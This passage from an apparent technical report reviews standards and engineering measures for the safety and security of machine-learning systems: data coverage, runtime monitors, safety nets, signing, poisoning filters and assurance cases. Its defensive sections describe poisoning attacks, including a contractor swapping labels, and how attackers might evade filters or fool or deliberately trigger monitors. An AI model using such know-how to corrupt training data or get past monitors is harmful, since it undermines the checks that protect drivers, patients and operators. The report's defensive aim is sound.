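Another clause covers generative AI, including large language models. The clauses on testing cover resistance to poisoning and adversarial attacks, confidentiality, and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Testers also have to state what they assume the attacker knows. This matters because the tests on commercial cars showed that attacks that work well on a model in the laboratory may fail on a real product, and occasionally attacks that do poorly in the laboratory work on the product.

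The draft aims to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, and it includes a clause on acceptance criteria. But providers can use alternatives where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if they justify this in their documentation. The introduction also states that the measures cannot guarantee security against all attacks. The draft therefore looks more like a structured way to justify a choice than a fixed pass mark.

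Conventional cybersecurity is outside the scope of prEN 18282. A provider could meet every clause and still run the model on a computer with a shared password, so the draft complements IEC 62443 or ISO/IEC 27001 but cannot replace them.

To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that draft standards for the AI Act could skip the final vote if the enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. If an expert had pointed out in June 2026 that one of the tests misses a common attack, the first edition might still contain the flaw. Once the Commission cites that edition, following it would give a presumption of conformity.

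#### prEN 18284 on dataset quality

The draft on datasets is more relevant to data coverage. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, it will define metrics and methods for assessing whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct. Work on it began in September 2024 and was still under way in July 2026.

A shared metric would be useful even without a threshold. One provider can report pairwise coverage and another the number of images, so a buyer cannot compare their datasets. If both had to report the same measure and list the attributes it is based on, the buyer could see which dataset has more gaps. But someone would still have to decide how many gaps are acceptable, and the draft's stated scope does not mention minimum values.

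#### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI, the third European standards body, has already published a security standard for AI, EN 304 223, which grew out of a voluntary UK government code of practice. The standard sets out 13 principles that apply from a system's design to its retirement, and it covers AI-specific attacks such as poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

"EN" marks it as a European standard, but it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act. The Commission has not cited it under the Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. A company can still use it as a baseline, and a customer can require it in a contract. Its provisions require developers and operators to take steps such as documenting data sources, but they do not set a maximum acceptable success rate for attacks.

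### Aviation

Among the regulators considered here, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most detailed expectations for data coverage. In its 2024 guidance for learned systems, EASA expects applicants to define the operational design domain (ODD), write their own requirements for data quality, and show that the data are complete and representative. EASA sets no minimum for completeness or representativeness, so the German Aerospace Center's team had to choose its own thresholds for collision avoidance.

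In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this approach into formal specifications in NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment published for comment. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them in a team, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. An NPA is not binding until it leads to adopted rules.

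The July 2026 amendment made the AI Act relevant to more of these rules by changing seven articles of the European Union's basic aviation law. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts new rules under those articles. The Commission still has considerable freedom and could, for example, set a stricter data requirement than Article 10's for collision avoidance, or a looser one for a system that pilots can easily check.

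### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety and AI in road vehicles. It extends the car industry's existing safety standards to learned components, and following it is voluntary. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard.

ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset much as safety engineers treat software. Developers derive requirements for the dataset from the vehicle's safety requirements, then design, build, check and maintain the dataset against them. For a pedestrian detector, a requirement might be that the data include people crossing between junctions at night. Developers have to explain why the requirements are sufficient, but ISO/PAS 8800 sets no minimum number of such scenes.

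This process would have been useful for Uber's test car, whose design did not account for jaywalking. Deriving data requirements would have included a formal step for asking where pedestrians cross, though the specification could not have ensured that the team answered correctly. Security is still covered mainly by ISO/SAE 21434.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for security and for changes to learned models. By law, makers of connected devices must plan for vulnerabilities, provide patches, list the software components they use, and have processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure. The law sets no measurable level of assurance, so makers propose tests and justify them to the FDA.

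A predetermined change control plan comes closer to setting a threshold. It lets a maker get changes to a device approved in advance instead of applying again for each one. For AI, the plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The method includes the data the maker will use and the performance a new version must achieve.

Suppose an X-ray company plans to retrain its pneumonia model every year. Its plan might require each version, tested on images from five hospitals, to detect at least 92% of cases overall and at least 88% in every age group. If next year's version detects 94% overall but 85% in children, the company can't release it under the plan, even though it exceeds the overall minimum.

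The maker proposes these figures, and the FDA reviews them when it authorises the plan. No general rule requires 92% or 88%, and another product's figures could be quite different. But the maker has to commit to its criteria before it knows how the new version will perform, so it can't adjust them to fit the result. The plans are optional, and the FDA could still authorise a weak one if it failed to notice that the plan left out an important group.

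### Cybersecurity profiles and industrial control

In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI. A profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes, to a particular subject. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It helps organisations decide which outcomes matter most, but it does not set a limit on how often a model may fail under attack or require data to cover particular operating conditions.

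The same month, CISA and security agencies in Australia and several other countries issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, including poor training data and drift, consider whether they need AI for the task, test and govern it, and keep people and fail-safe mechanisms in control. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions in industrial plants.

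That last recommendation is clearer than most thresholds, because an inspector can see whether a language model has authority over a shutdown valve. But it is only guidance, and it does not help an operator decide whether a narrower model, such as one trained only on gas readings, has enough data.

### The rules compared

In the table, "justified choice" means that the company selects a measure or level and has to defend it.

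| Document | Status | Data coverage | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Law, not yet applicable | Justified choice | Justified choice |
| prEN 18284 | Draft | Common metrics, no minimum in its stated scope | Silent |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Silent | Criteria planned, with justified alternatives |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published, not cited under the AI Act | Silent | Baseline measures, no measurable threshold |
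| EASA guidance and NPA 2025-07 | Guidance and proposal | Justified choice | Justified choice |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Justified choice | Left mainly to ISO/SAE 21434 |
| FDA security rules | Law and guidance | Silent | Justified choice |
| FDA change control plans | Optional, binding on those who use them | Thresholds for one product | Mostly left to the security rules |
| NIST profile | Voluntary draft | Silent | Justified choice |
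| Joint industrial guidance | Voluntary | Names the risk, no threshold | Justified choice |

None of these documents sets a general minimum for data coverage or a maximum success rate for attacks.

### The case for leaving thresholds open

A general threshold should be avoided partly because systems differ too much. A rule requiring data to cover 95% of pairs would be easy to meet for a device with four attributes and might be pointless for a street camera with 40. The mixed results of the pilot study on skewed data also count against a single minimum number of examples per condition.

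A threshold would also give companies a reason to adjust how they measure coverage. In the pedestrian example, excluding one combination raised pair coverage from 75% to 80%. If the law required 80%, a company under pressure to launch would be tempted to make that exclusion. Regulators could require a standard list of attributes, but that list would omit conditions that matter only for some products.

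Security tests become outdated. If a rule required a sign-recognition system to resist 95% of the attacks on an official list, developers would train their models against that list, and the score would then be a poor measure of resistance to an attack published the following month. ENISA found parts of the research too immature for a full standard, and a threshold set too early might keep weak methods acceptable for years.

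### The case against

When a requirement is open-ended, assessors can reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence. For example, a dataset with 5% night images against a target of 30% was "poor" by one of the German Aerospace Center's measures and a "fail" by the other. Under Article 10, one assessor could accept this dataset as "sufficiently representative" and another could reject it without either being clearly wrong.

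Companies can also choose the most flattering measure after seeing the results. Suppose there are five reasonable ways to measure representativeness, and a mediocre dataset has a 30% chance of passing each. If the measures were independent, the chance of passing at least one would be

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

In practice the measures overlap, so the chance would be lower, but it would still exceed 30%.

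Open requirements make enforcement harder too. To rebut the presumption that a system complies, an authority has to show that the system falls short, which is difficult if nobody has defined the required level. Careful companies are also at a disadvantage, because they pay for thousands of extra test scenes while a competitor that skips them sells a product with the same legal status.

Aviation, which supporters of thresholds sometimes cite, is a weaker precedent than it seems. Engineers aim for a catastrophic failure to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, but nobody demonstrates that rate by flying. Supporting it at 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or a century for a fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts, and a learned model has no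 such parts. For software, aviation standards mostly prescribe how rigorously to develop and check it.

The objections to thresholds apply most strongly to a single figure for every product, and much less to requiring each provider to fix its own figures in advance, as FDA change control plans do. Before seeing the test results, a provider would have to state its conditions, its measures, and the minimum result for each condition and patient group. It could still choose easy targets, but an assessor could challenge them before the provider had a finished product to defend. The EU could introduce much of this through the standards it is still drafting, since Article 15 already requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

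## Technical measures that close gaps or limit the damage

The rules mostly leave the choice of measures to providers, so it matters how well each one works. Engineers can fill gaps in the data or limit the damage when the system encounters a case the data doesn't cover. They can defend against attacks by protecting the data and model files, making the model harder to fool, or keeping intruders away from it.

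### Collecting the missing combinations

The most direct remedy is to list the missing combinations and record examples of them. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) describes a process for designing city-driving datasets in which developers compare the operational design domain (ODD) they have defined with the one they have recorded, and use the difference to plan new recordings. The process includes the sensor set-up in the dataset's description, because a camera mounted in a different position records the same street differently.

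*WiCompass* (Liang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of training examples can matter for radar systems that estimate a person's posture. With all 27 actions in the training data, the average joint-position error was about 51 mm. When one action at a time was left out, the error on the missing action averaged about 122 mm. Leaving out left-hand waving caused a large error even though right-hand waving stayed in the data. But discarding 70% of the examples at random raised the error by less than 2%, because so many were near-duplicates.

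One method for choosing which human postures to record with radar uses a large library of motion-capture recordings as a reference. It finds postures in the library that the existing radar data barely cover and proposes them for the next recording session. Its developers report that this gives better accuracy on unfamiliar postures than conventional collection with the same number of samples.

The method can't propose a posture that the library lacks. It also drops extreme outliers before selecting targets. Many of these may be recording errors, but a worker slumped over a machine could look like an outlier too.

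Filling gaps also changes the proportions in a dataset. Stefani and colleagues check proportions first and combinations second, because data added to fix the proportions would make an earlier check of the combinations outdated. The opposite problem seems worse, because adding rare combinations distorts the proportions, whereas new data can't remove a combination that is already present. Developers therefore need to check the proportions again at the end or re-weight their results.

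### Synthetic data

Some situations, such as a child running in front of a car, are too rare or dangerous to film. Developers can create images of them with a simulator or an image generator, which also supplies exact labels.

*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) tested whether synthetic driving scenes can stand in for a region where developers have no real training data. It used two object detectors, DETR3D and PETR, and scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects without false detections:

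| Training data | DETR3D | PETR |
|---|---|---|
| Real, from the target region | 48.8 | 55.2 |
| Real, from elsewhere | 40.0 | 50.6 |
| Synthetic only | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| Real from elsewhere plus synthetic | 51.0 | 55.8 |

The mixture did slightly better than real data from the target region, but for DETR3D the gain came from objects 30 to 50 metres away. Within 15 metres, where a car has the least time to brake, DETR3D scored 84.7 with the mixture and 86.9 with real data from the region. The synthetic data included scenes from a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of the region. Without those scenes, DETR3D scored only 29.4 with synthetic data alone, so somebody still has to survey the region to build the twin.

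Smaller additions of synthetic data can help with rare objects. In *SynthDrive* (2025), adding 20% synthetic data to a real driving dataset raised precision by 2.1% overall and by 4.0% for motorcycles, which are scarce in real data.

Training on synthetic data alone can fail badly. *UnrealEvent* (2026) describes a detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. After training only on simulated scenes, the detector missed about 90% of real pedestrians and 87% of real vehicles. Further training on real recordings helped much more with vehicles than with pedestrians. The simulator had used six vehicle models but only one human body, which probably explains part of the difference. A coverage report on light, weather and place would not have revealed this imbalance in the models.

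*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, traces the gap between synthetic and real images to differences in objects, surroundings, sensors, backgrounds and scene composition. Developers can measure this gap only with real test data. But they tend to simulate the conditions for which they have the fewest real images, so they also have the fewest to test on.

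### Restricting the ODD

If developers can't cover a condition, they can set operating limits that exclude it. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes how to set such limits for automated valet parking. The method starts from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and traces its causes back to conditions that sensors can measure, including light, rain, visibility and speed. An algorithm then refines the limits using records of simulated drives.

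Engineers have to check the refined limits. One published rule covers driving faster than about 57 km/h in heavy rain. If its fog value is visibility in metres, as the paper's list of units indicates, the rule permits driving when visibility is below 2.6 km and forbids it when visibility is better. The algorithm may have picked up a chance pattern in the simulated data.

Sensible limits on a model's operating conditions may still include conditions in which it fails. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The researchers set permitted ranges for the aircraft's position and angles, and trained the model only on images within them. About 20.5% of the 2,212 test images lay outside the ranges. The published figures imply that the model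 made errors on 22% of those images and on 20% of the rest. The ranges describe a normal landing, which is a reasonable basis for an ODD, but they do little to identify the images on which the model is likely to make errors.

Operators can also only enforce limits they can measure. The ODD for the runway model required clear daylight as well, but the dataset contained no weather information, so the team could not check that condition.

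### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks inputs or outputs during use and triggers a fallback when they look unsafe or unfamiliar. The fallback can be to stop the car, abort the landing or call a person. Each false alarm therefore disrupts operation or takes up someone's time, and false alarms can greatly outnumber real ones.

Consider a monitor that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 2% of familiar ones. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, 100,000 inputs give:

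| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unfamiliar inputs | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 familiar inputs | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Only 95 of 2,093 alarms are real, or about 1 in 22. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

A camera system that checks ten images per second would raise about 720 false alarms an hour. Engineers could require three flagged images in a row before the fallback starts. If errors were independent, this would leave about one false trigger every three and a half hours, and the monitor would still catch 86% of unfamiliar events that last exactly three images. But errors in neighbouring images are rarely independent. A low sun that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next two as well.

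Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on the runway model. The first enforces the permitted ranges for the aircraft. The second flags images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values or number of edges. The third compares values inside the network with those it produced during correct detections. The table below uses their results, and the last column follows from the others:

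| Monitor | Images rejected | Undetected errors, as a share of all images | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Permitted ranges | 20.5% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| Unusual images | 19.1% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 10.5% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors roughly halved the number of undetected errors, but mostly by rejecting many images. They rejected 40.8% of all images, and the model had handled most of these correctly (31.1% of all images). Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced undetected errors to about 12.0%, not much worse than the 10.5% achieved with the monitors. The monitor for internal values was the most selective.

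A monitor that enforces the ODD is supposed to reject images from outside it, even if the model is right about them. Dario and colleagues also counted a detection as correct only if it matched the runway closely. But they conclude that the system would be available too rarely for safety-critical use.

They also tested artificially damaged images. With the strongest noise, the model failed on 81.6% of the images, and the monitor for unusual images rejected every one. The monitor did worse with a moderate frosted-glass blur. The model's error rate was 38.6% without the monitor and about 40.6% on the images the monitor accepted.

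In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor for a more specific task, predicting when a detector will miss a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and raises an alarm when the two diverge. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people overall and 84.5% of those in images the monitor accepted, with the monitor's threshold set for 5% false alarms.

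The paper concludes that results are similar for new kinds of image, but its figures contradict this. Across six unfamiliar kinds, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the share rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. For bad weather, the kind most relevant to cars, it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The gain on ordinary photographs may depend partly on rejecting crowded scenes, because a detector is more likely to miss somebody in a group of 20 than in a group of two. Such a monitor could trigger the fallback constantly on a busy street.

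A learned monitor needs assurance too. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their method for deriving an ODD because such a detector would need its own training and assurance, and even another ODD. According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a shift in the data may require developers to retrain both the model and the monitor, and to revise the safety case.

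### A safety net for collision avoidance

A safety net switches control to a conventional component wherever the learned model is known to fail. At the gas plant, a simple rule could trigger a shutdown above a fixed concentration, whatever the model's output. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built a more ambitious safety net for aircraft in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. It corrects every known error of a neural network.

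Their starting point was ACAS X, a new generation of collision-avoidance systems, which selects its advice from a table that engineers calculate in advance. The table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while one current flight management computer has 512 MB. A neural network can compress the table, but it makes some errors. The team handled these as follows:

1. They trained small networks to reproduce the table.
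2. They ran the networks on every point of the table's grid and compared the results.
3. They stored the correct advice for each point where a network was wrong.
4. In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest grid point. It uses the stored advice if there is any for that point, and otherwise the network's.

They did this for two simplified open-source systems, VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart:

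| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Time per decision on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

ACAS X updates its advice about once per second, so both are easily fast enough. A worse network would lengthen the list of corrections but would not make the system less safe at the grid points. The safety argument is much stronger than one based on a good test score, because the team tested every input for which it claims correct advice.

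The guarantee depends on rounding, though. The horizontal grid has steps of 9 degrees in bearing, so rounding can shift the other aircraft by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 3,100 feet sideways at a distance of 40,000 feet. The original systems interpolated between grid points instead of rounding. A 2021 study proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

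It is also doubtful whether these two demonstrations need a neural network. One byte per grid point is enough to record which of the five or nine possible advisories applies. A plain table could therefore give the same advice in about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than either safety net. The team estimates that a more compact format would reduce the vertical safety net to 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would reduce the plain table to about 17 MiB.

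The case for compression has to rest on the full specification, which is far larger than the demonstrations:

| | Demonstration | Full specification |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of both aircraft, horizontal system | Fixed at about 118 knots | 0 to 600 knots |
| Distance to the other aircraft | Up to 56,000 feet | Up to about 85,000 feet |
| Vertical speed | Up to 6,000 feet per minute | Up to 10,000 feet per minute |
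| Vertical advisories | 9 | About 14 |
| Grid points per network, horizontal | 53,792 | About 1.2 billion |
| Grid points per network, vertical | 4.05 million | About 130 million |

If the full vertical system also used nine networks with the same error rate, it would need about 26 million corrections, which would take about 7.3 GB in the present format or 0.44 GB in the compact one. A plain table with two advisories per byte would take nearly 0.6 GB. In the compact format, the safety net might barely fit on the 512 MB computer, which is too small for the plain table, but the error rate at that scale is unknown.

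The approach also needs a known right answer for every input. Collision avoidance has one because the table is the specification, and any mistake in the table carries over to the safety net. No table covers every possible street image, so a car needs a simpler fallback, such as radar-based emergency braking.

### Recording and signing data, models and components

The first defence against tampering is to know where the data came from. A provenance record shows who collected each item, when and with which sensor, who labelled it, and how it has changed since. Suppose an audit of a plant's 20,000 gas-sensor recordings finds a falsified one. If the record shows that it came from a contractor who supplied 1,000 of the recordings, the plant can remove or recheck those first, whereas without the record it would have to suspect all 20,000.

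A digital signature protects the files afterwards. The supplier calculates a short fingerprint of the dataset or model and signs it with a secret key. The plant recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature before loading the file. Changing even one number in the model changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. Signing is especially useful for a safety net, whose corrections fit only one set of network parameters. An attacker who replaced the network alone could introduce errors that the corrections do not cover, so the supplier should sign the network and the safety net together.

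A component list names the software libraries in a product and their versions, and can also include datasets and base models. When someone discloses a flaw in a library, a hospital can use these lists to look up which of its devices contain that library.

None of these measures shows that what the supplier delivered was sound. If a base model has a hidden backdoor, including the model in a component list gives no warning of the backdoor until somebody discovers it.

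### Filtering out poisoned data

A poisoning filter searches the training data for examples that look tampered with. One common approach converts each example into a list of numbers, as embedding-based coverage measures do, and removes examples that lie far from others with the same label. A recording of a leak labelled "normal" should stand out among normal recordings.

Since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the dataset, the test of a filter is how many it leaves behind. If 250 are enough, as in their experiments, and the filter removes a fraction $r$, an attacker has to plant

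$$k = \frac{250}{1-r}$$

If a filter catches 90% of an attacker's examples, the attacker must supply 2,500 for 250 to get through. This is a serious obstacle for a contractor who supplies 1,000 recordings, but perhaps not for somebody who can publish thousands of web pages. The calculation assumes the attacker can't make the examples look ordinary. A careful attacker would try, and the filter might then catch far fewer than 90%.

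### Adversarial training and certified robustness

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered inputs by including them in training. The standard form, which dates from 2017, replaces the usual average error with the error after the worst change found within a limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\bigr)$$

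Here $\delta_i$ is the change to example $x_i$. For each example, the algorithm first searches for a harmful change and then adjusts the model to resist it. If the search takes ten steps, training needs about 11 times as much computation. The model often becomes somewhat less accurate on unaltered inputs. Because the search may miss the worst change, good results against known attacks don't show that the model would resist a stronger one.

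Certified robustness guarantees that the model's answer for an input $x$ stays the same under every change $\delta$ smaller than a radius $R$. It does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

Randomised smoothing, a method from 2019, works even with large networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model gives that answer for at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half, then

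$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.5 and engineers want to certify the answer "pedestrian". If all of 299 noisy copies give that answer, $p$ is at least 99% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for passed tests. The certified radius is then

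$$R = 0.5 \times 2.33 \approx 1.16$$

In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker could change every value by about 0.003 without exceeding this radius. That is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, so nobody would see the change. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of their 1,200 values by 0.5 produces a change of about 17, or 15 times the radius, so the certificate gives no protection against it.

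Engineers could use other certificates for stickers, since these cover patches of limited size. A certificate is therefore useful only if its limit matches the changes described in the threat model. Smoothing also takes time, because in this example the car would have to run its network 299 times for each certified answer.

### Separating networks

Network separation puts the computer that runs the model, and the equipment it controls, on a different network from the office computers. A firewall can limit the connections between the two networks. A data diode is a stricter option, a device whose hardware lets data flow in only one direction. The gas plant could use one to send readings to its head office while blocking commands from there.

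This separation makes it much harder for an intruder in the office network to replace gas readings or block a shutdown. It does not protect against the contractor's falsified recordings or a sticker in front of a camera, because these reach the model through its intended inputs. Separation can also fail, for instance when a technician connects an infected laptop to install an update.

### When the measures work against each other

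A poisoning filter looks for unusual examples, so it can also remove the ones that improve coverage. The dataset in the earlier case had 50 clean images of foggy nights and 250 poisoned ones. If a filter removes 90% of the poisoned images, but also 80% of the clean ones because fog at night is unusual, 10 clean images and 25 poisoned ones remain. The poisoned share of the foggy-night images falls only from 83% to 71%.

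The coverage report would not show the loss, because the attacker's images alone could have kept the condition "covered" even if the filter had removed all 50 honest images.

A better procedure is to set suspicious images aside for a person to check and to measure coverage again after any deletion. Provenance records help with the check, because an unusual image from a planned recording session is less suspicious than one from an unknown source. However, using these records to remove all of the contractor's data can create a new gap if he was the only supplier of hydrogen leak recordings.

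An attacker can try to fool the monitor as well as the model. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that changes designed to deceive both their detector and DINO could go unnoticed, but they did not test such an attack.

Alternatively, an attacker can trigger the monitor on purpose. In the runway experiments, the strongest increase in brightness made the monitor for unusual images reject every image, including the 39.5% that the model still handled correctly. The team brightened the images by computer, but shining a strong light at a real camera might have a similar effect. If the fallback is itself dangerous, such as stopping in the middle of a motorway, the attacker can cause harm without fooling the model.

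Separation makes it harder to keep a monitor up to date. Developers need recent data from the plant to notice a shift, and the plant needs to receive the retrained model. A data diode can let the data out, but somebody will probably have to carry the new model to the control room on a storage device. Checking the supplier's signature there would catch a file altered on the way.

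## Assurance cases that combine safety and security

A carmaker may have good coverage figures, signed model files and a runtime monitor, each managed by a different team. In an assurance case, engineers explain why these measures together make the car acceptably safe and secure. Writing one can also reveal that one team's evidence depends on another's work, which is easy to miss when each team keeps its own records.

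### The parts of a case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object, such as "this detector misses no more than one pedestrian in 10,000". Evidence is something that establishes relevant facts, such as a test report. The argument is the rule that connects the two, for example that about 30,000 independent tests without a miss support the claim at 95% confidence.

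That argument relies on an assumption, taken as true without proof, that the tests resemble the situations the car will meet.

A defeater is a reason why a claim, its evidence or the argument might fail. A rebutting defeater, such as a video of the detector missing pedestrians, suggests that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the test images came from the training set, the detector may still be good, but the test report no longer shows that it is.

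Engineers often draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it, and evidence at the end of each branch. When the main claim is about safety, they usually call the document a safety case. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) uses "assurance case" for a broader kind of case that can also cover security.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

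AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the safety case of a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with an argument template that developers complete with their own evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a hypothetical stop sign detector.

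**Stage 1, scoping.** The team starts from the hazards of the whole car and works out what the detector has to do. In the example, it must:

- recognise a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres
- report a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames
- place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position

The case assumes that the car's wider safety process has identified the right requirements. The first requirement needs careful wording because, if testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector that always detects 19 signs out of 20 could pass without ever detecting the other one.

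**Stage 2, requirements for the model.** Developers turn the Stage 1 requirements into measurable ones for the model. The stop-sign detector must have a mean average precision of at least 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1, across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Developers must also show that 0.90 is high enough to meet the Stage 1 requirements, which is hard because a single average combines missed signs, false detections and position errors.

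**Stage 3 (data)** introduces requirements for four properties of the data: relevance to the place of use, completeness, accuracy and balance. In the example, completeness requires images of every viable combination of the six features, which could number up to 1,728. Balance differs from representativeness because it requires the same number of images for each road sign, whether the sign is rare or common.

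The example also shows the kind of compromise an assurance case has to record. The images come from Germany, so the developers remove signs that British roads do not have. They also find too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones.

Developers use one dataset to build the model and another for their own tests. A separate team keeps a third, the verification data, hidden from them. This third dataset is designed to contain many difficult cases, so it is not representative of ordinary use.

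**Stage 4, training.** Developers record why they chose a type of model, its settings and the final version.

In **stage 5, verification**, people independent of the developers test the model on the hidden data. They may also prove some properties mathematically, for example that a limited amount of simulated fog never changes the model's answer for any image in the set.

In stage 6, deployment, the team lists its assumptions about the hardware and surroundings, tests the model inside the whole system, and plans how to monitor it.

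AMLAS has no stage for security. Hawkins and colleagues count a security requirement as a safety requirement only if it affects how safety-critical the model's output is. Poisoning meets that condition when it makes a detector miss people, so a team can include it. In Stage 6, Hawkins and colleagues also name adversarial behaviour as a source of bad inputs. But the data checks in Stage 3 mainly address honest mistakes. Some checks, such as having several people agree on each label, could also expose an attacker, though the method doesn't prompt a team to ask who could have altered the data on purpose.

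Other teams have used AMLAS for sepsis treatment advice and wildfire alerts. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a published safety case for the machine-learning component of an emergency braking system that reacts to pedestrians.

### A short case for a pedestrian detector

A carmaker might, for example, design a pedestrian detector for city streets at up to 30 mph, by day or night, in dry weather or rain. Fog is outside the detector's operational design domain (ODD), so the car must stop safely if it encounters fog. The carmaker considers the detector acceptably safe if it misses no more than one pedestrian in 10,000.

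The main claim is that the detector is acceptably safe in this ODD. Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The data teach the model about every condition in the ODD | Images of all 8 combinations of light, weather and place | The labels are correct | Someone labelled pedestrians as empty road |
| B. The detector meets the target | About 30,000 test encounters without a miss | The tests resemble real use | The test data share a fault with the training data |
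| C. Nobody has tampered with the data or model | Signed files, provenance records and access logs | Suppliers delivered honest data | A supplier falsified the data before signing them |
| D. The car stays inside the ODD | Tests of the fog sensor and the safe stop | The sensor also works at night | Headlight glare blinds the sensor |

The argument is that a detector will meet the target in use if it has learned from every condition, has passed representative tests, has not been tampered with and stays within its limits. This argument relies on the premises of the coverage argument, including that the ODD lists every condition that matters.

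### How poisoned data defeat the coverage claim

Suppose the dataset has 100,000 images, of which 800 show rainy nights between junctions, 400 with pedestrians and 400 without. A labelling contractor swaps the labels on those 800, marking the images with pedestrians as empty road and the empty ones as containing pedestrians.

The model now learns not to detect people on rainy nights between junctions, but every coverage figure is unchanged. All eight combinations are still present, each with the same number of images and the same number labelled "pedestrian", and the proportions still match the target.

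This is an undercutting defeater for claim A. The coverage report is still accurate, but it no longer supports the claim that the model can learn what it needs from the data. If the contractor also labelled the test images, claim B has the same problem. The signatures for claim C are still valid because the contractor changed the labels before anyone signed the files.

The detector would also trigger braking for people who are not there, so somebody would probably notice soon after release. A more careful attacker would relabel only the pedestrians. That would change the number of pedestrian labels by 400 in 100,000 images, which developers could easily overlook.

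The table shows claims A and C as separate branches, although A depends on C. The case needs an extra claim, that the labels are correct, with its own evidence. Someone who does not work for the contractor could relabel a sample. The choice of sample matters a lot:

- In 200 images drawn at random from the whole dataset, a reviewer would expect to find one or two swapped labels and has a 20% chance of finding none. One or two would look like ordinary mistakes.
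- In five images from each of the eight combinations, 40 in all, the reviewer would find all five wrong for rainy nights between junctions.

The smaller sample works because the attack follows a condition on the team's list, which a hidden trigger would not.

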